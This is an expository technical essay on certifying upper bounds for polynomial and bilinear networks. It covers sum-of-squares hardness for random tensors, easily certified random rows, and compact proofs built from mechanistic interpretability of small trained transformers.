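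Near a test input a, the discarded part matters less, because we can compute its value at a exactly and only have to bound how much it changes. Within distance r of a, it changes by at most 2‖Ra‖r + ρr², where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of R.

If another layer follows, we need a bound on the error in the whole output vector. The exact bound is NP-hard to compute, but a singular value decomposition gives a simple upper bound. Pearce and colleagues flatten the interaction tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then decompose it. If we keep the k largest singular values, the error vector has length at most σ_{k+1}‖x‖², where σ_{k+1} is the largest singular value we discard.

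Later layers can amplify this error, as they do in branch and bound. If the first layer's output is 1% too long, four more bilinear layers without biases make the final output 17% too large. A sound bound has to allow for this unless one can show that errors in different layers partly cancel.

### Finding a large value and ruling one out

Random weights are a natural model of a network without special structure. *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein, 2019) distinguishes optimisation from certification. An optimisation algorithm returns an input with a large output, while a certification algorithm returns an upper bound that must hold for every matrix, including very unlikely ones, and should be small for typical ones.

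They study quadratic forms xᵀWx in which W is a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries of variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal), and each input is 1/√n or −1/√n. For large n:

- The true maximum is about 1.526, a value that comes from the physics of disordered magnets (the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model).
- Taking the signs of the top eigenvector gives about 1.273. An algorithm that Andrea Montanari published in 2018 gets as close to the true maximum as desired, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the model. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK–model ground state free energy* (2025) reports about 0.76 in units where the true maximum is 0.763.
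- The largest eigenvalue certifies an upper bound of 2, and the basic semidefinite relaxation does no better.

Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify a bound below 2 for typical W. They construct a second kind of random matrix by keeping the eigenvalues of W but rotating its top eigenvectors, so that some combination of them is almost exactly a vector with entries ±1/√n. The maximum is then close to 2. An efficient algorithm that certified a bound of 1.9 for ordinary random matrices could not certify it for the rotated ones, where it is false, so the algorithm could distinguish the two kinds. Bandeira and colleagues show that no low-degree polynomial in the matrix entries can distinguish them. Extending this result to all polynomial-time algorithms relies on a conjecture, which has been successful so far.

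The same argument does not apply to search algorithms. Given a rotated matrix, a search algorithm can correctly return an input with value 1.52 even though a better input exists. A relaxation always produces a valid upper bound, so it has to solve the harder problem of certification. This is why Bandeira and colleagues expect methods that solve a relaxation and round the result to fall short of the maximum on these matrices, while Montanari's algorithm reaches it. Mrinalkanti Ghosh and four colleagues proved in 2020, without assuming the conjecture, that sum-of-squares proofs cannot prove a bound below 2 even if their degree is a small power of n.

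Random 3SAT formulas show an even larger gap. If a formula has many clauses per variable, every assignment satisfies at most about 7/8 of the clauses, and a random assignment satisfies about that many. But lower bounds suggest that sum-of-squares proofs of practical degree can't show that even one clause must fail unless the number of clauses is well above n^1.5, where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, n^1.5 is about 32,000.

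### Random cubics and quartics on a sphere

On a sphere, the gap appears at degree 3. For a tensor with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, the true maximum of its associated polynomial on the unit sphere is about 1.657√n at order 3 and 1.794√n at order 4.

Eliran Subag published a search algorithm in 2018 that nearly reaches these values. It starts at the origin and repeatedly takes a short step at right angles to the current point, in the direction where the form curves upwards most, until it reaches the sphere. For a cubic at distance r from the origin, the largest second derivative in such a direction is about 2√6 · r√n, so a step that increases the squared distance by δ gains about √6 · r√n · δ. Adding up these gains as the squared distance grows from 0 to 1 gives (2/3)√6 · √n ≈ 1.633√n, which is 98.6% of the maximum.

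As with the 2-to-4 norm, the largest eigenvalue of M, here restricted to symmetric vectors, gives a certified bound on the quartic (x ⊗ x)ᵀM(x ⊗ x). The symmetric vectors form a space of about n²/2 dimensions, and the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix grows with the square root of its dimension, so for a random M the bound is about n. It is loose because it covers every symmetric vector, not only the vectors x ⊗ x that inputs produce. For n = 784, the eigenvalue bound is about 784, while the true maximum is about 50 and search finds a value of about 48.5.

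A sum-of-squares program can improve on this eigenvalue by choosing a better M, but Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Lee (2016), in *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere*, proved that a degree-4 proof gains at most a constant factor. They also showed that, for random tensors of order d, a degree-q proof gives a bound that exceeds the true maximum by a factor of at most about (n/q)^(d/4−1/2), ignoring logarithms. At fixed q, this is n^(1/4) for cubics and n^(1/2) for quartics. Halving the factor for a quartic requires quadrupling q, and the program takes n^O(q) time.

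| Random form | Domain | True maximum | Efficient search | Sum-of-squares bound, fixed degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Sphere | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quadratic | Entries ±1/√n | 1.526 | As close to 1.526 as desired | 2 |
| Cubic | Sphere | 1.657√n | 1.633√n | Order n^(3/4) |
| Quartic | Sphere | 1.794√n | 1.732√n | Order n |

Raising the proof's degree much further hardly improves the bound. Hopkins, Raghavendra and colleagues (2017) proved in *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* that for every small ε > 0, the bound for order d is still at least n^(d/4−ε) when the degree is as high as n^(cε), for some constant c > 0. They also proved that for many random problems with hidden structure, the largest eigenvalue of a single matrix works as well as a sum-of-squares program. The entries of this matrix are low-degree polynomials in the data, so computing the eigenvalue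 can take much less time than solving the program.

Ahmadi and Majumdar's exact bounds for random quartics are compatible with the theorems, because their quartics had at most 25 inputs, while the theorems concern large n and leave constants open. The distribution of the coefficients also matters, since pure powers such as x₁⁴ carry much more weight when every coefficient has the same variance than they do in a random tensor.

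*A moment-based approach to the injective norm of random tensors* (2026) gives a different upper bound that holds for every tensor. The bound is the 2k-th root of a known constant times the average of the 2k-th power of the multilinear form over random unit vectors. For k = 1, this is the Euclidean norm of the tensor's entries, which is about n² for a random quartic. To get within a constant factor of √n, k must grow in proportion to n, and expanding the power then produces exponentially many terms. The method is therefore useful for proving where the true maximum lies, but it doesn't give an efficient certificate.

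### Random rows that are easy to certify

The two-layer networks from the 2-to-4 norm problem can behave much better. Suppose the output is the average of ⟨a_i, x⟩⁴ over many rows a_i, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and the identity as covariance matrix. On the unit sphere, the average of ⟨a, x⟩² over the distribution is 1, so

average of ⟨a, x⟩⁴ = 1 + variance of ⟨a, x⟩².

Since ⟨a, x⟩² = aᵀMa with M = xxᵀ, this variance is a quadratic form in the entries of M, so an eigenvalue bounds it. For Gaussian rows that eigenvalue is 2, so the certified bound is 3, which is exact. If we applied the eigenvalue test to the fourth powers without separating out the average, the bound would be n + 2, or 786 for 784 inputs.

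Storozhenko (2026), in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions*, extends this to all log-concave distributions, whose density is e^(−V) for some convex function V. These include Gaussian distributions, exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex bodies. For fourth powers, a recent inequality by Letwin bounds the variance by 8, which gives a certified bound of 9. For every even power m, Storozhenko proved that sums of squares certify a bound of (Cm)^m, where C is a universal constant that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The true maximum can also grow at this rate.

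*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) proves a similar theorem for distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. Controlling finitely many moments isn't enough if the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis holds, because then, for any chosen order, some distribution has Gaussian-like moments up to that order but no constant certified bound even for fourth powers.

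These theorems apply to the whole distribution. *Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (2017) shows that the certificate also holds for a large enough sample of rows, but real layers have too few. If a unit input is aligned with a row of squared length n, the fourth power of their inner product is n², so the average over m rows is at least n²/m. With n = 784 inputs, a layer would need more than 600,000 rows to keep this bound below 1.

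The eigenvalue test still works on a narrow layer. With 256 rows, the required eigenvalue comes from a 256 × 256 matrix built from ⟨a_i, a_j⟩², so computing it takes a fraction of a second.

### Proofs built from an explanation of the network

Trained weights are neither random nor chosen to make the problem hard, and the best evidence about them comes from attempts to turn explanations of small networks into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. These networks contain a softmax, so they are not polynomials, but proofs for either kind of network must bound the effect of what an explanation leaves out.

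The networks work by attending exponentially more to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. One proof uses the convexity of the softmax to reduce the task to sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Shorter proofs use more of this explanation and replace matrices with low-rank approximations.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
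| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations, with a refined error bound | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same approximations, with a standard error bound | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The last two rows differ mainly in how they bound the discarded part. The main attention matrix appears well suited to a low-rank approximation because its largest singular value is about 620 times the second. However, Gross and colleagues found that approximating each of the matrix's factors separately, and assuming the errors combined in the worst possible way, gave a bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which was too loose to prove anything. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not combine in the worst way.

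*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses symmetry to bound the accuracy of networks trained to compose two permutations of five objects. From the weights, the verifier constructs an idealised network whose score for an answer z to the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Its margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 input pairs. The verifier then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The proof runs three times faster than trying every input and certifies at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not get useful bounds from two earlier explanations of the same networks.

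*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral over an angle, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. This let them compute error bounds smaller than the quantity being approximated, in time proportional to the number of weights.

This explanation would work even better for a polynomial network. If the units squared their inputs, as in networks that Andrey Gromov studied in 2023, instead of applying a ReLU, the integrand would contain only the frequencies 0, 2 and 4. Three equally spaced angles would then give the integral exactly. Trained angles are only roughly evenly spaced, so a proof would still have to bound their deviation from even spacing.

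For larger models, the bounds are still too weak. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents the activations of many layers with one set of features. If ε is the error bound before a layer, the bound after it is Kε plus the layer's own approximation error, where K limits how much the layer can stretch distances. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds are informative within a single layer but not for the whole model. The same recursion applies to a bilinear layer, where K is at most 2r times the tensor spectral norm on a ball of radius r.

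Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certified how far sparse autoencoders can deviate from the GPT-2 activations they are meant to reproduce when words are replaced with synonyms. Training an autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Their verifier can't track a set of inputs through the whole model, so they estimate the set of possible activations at each layer from examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find parts of vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs.

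### What nobody has measured on trained polynomial networks

Nobody seems to have published proofs of this kind for trained bilinear networks, although their weights are easier to analyse than those of ReLU networks. Pearce and colleagues measured how much truncation reduces accuracy, but did not prove a bound on the discarded part. Their image classifiers had only one or two bilinear layers, and in language models they analysed individual layers rather than the whole network. A decomposition of the whole network branches at every layer, so the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

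It is also unclear whether trained quartics, like random ones, have a large gap between the highest value search finds and the upper bound that can be certified. One could measure this gap by running local search and a sum-of-squares program on the same two-layer network. The true maximum lies between the two results, so a small gap would show that the network is easy to certify. A large gap could mean that the search missed the maximum, that the certified bound is loose, or both. The sum-of-squares program is too large with all 784 pixels as inputs, but if the network started with a linear map to 20 dimensions, the program's matrix would have only 231 rows.
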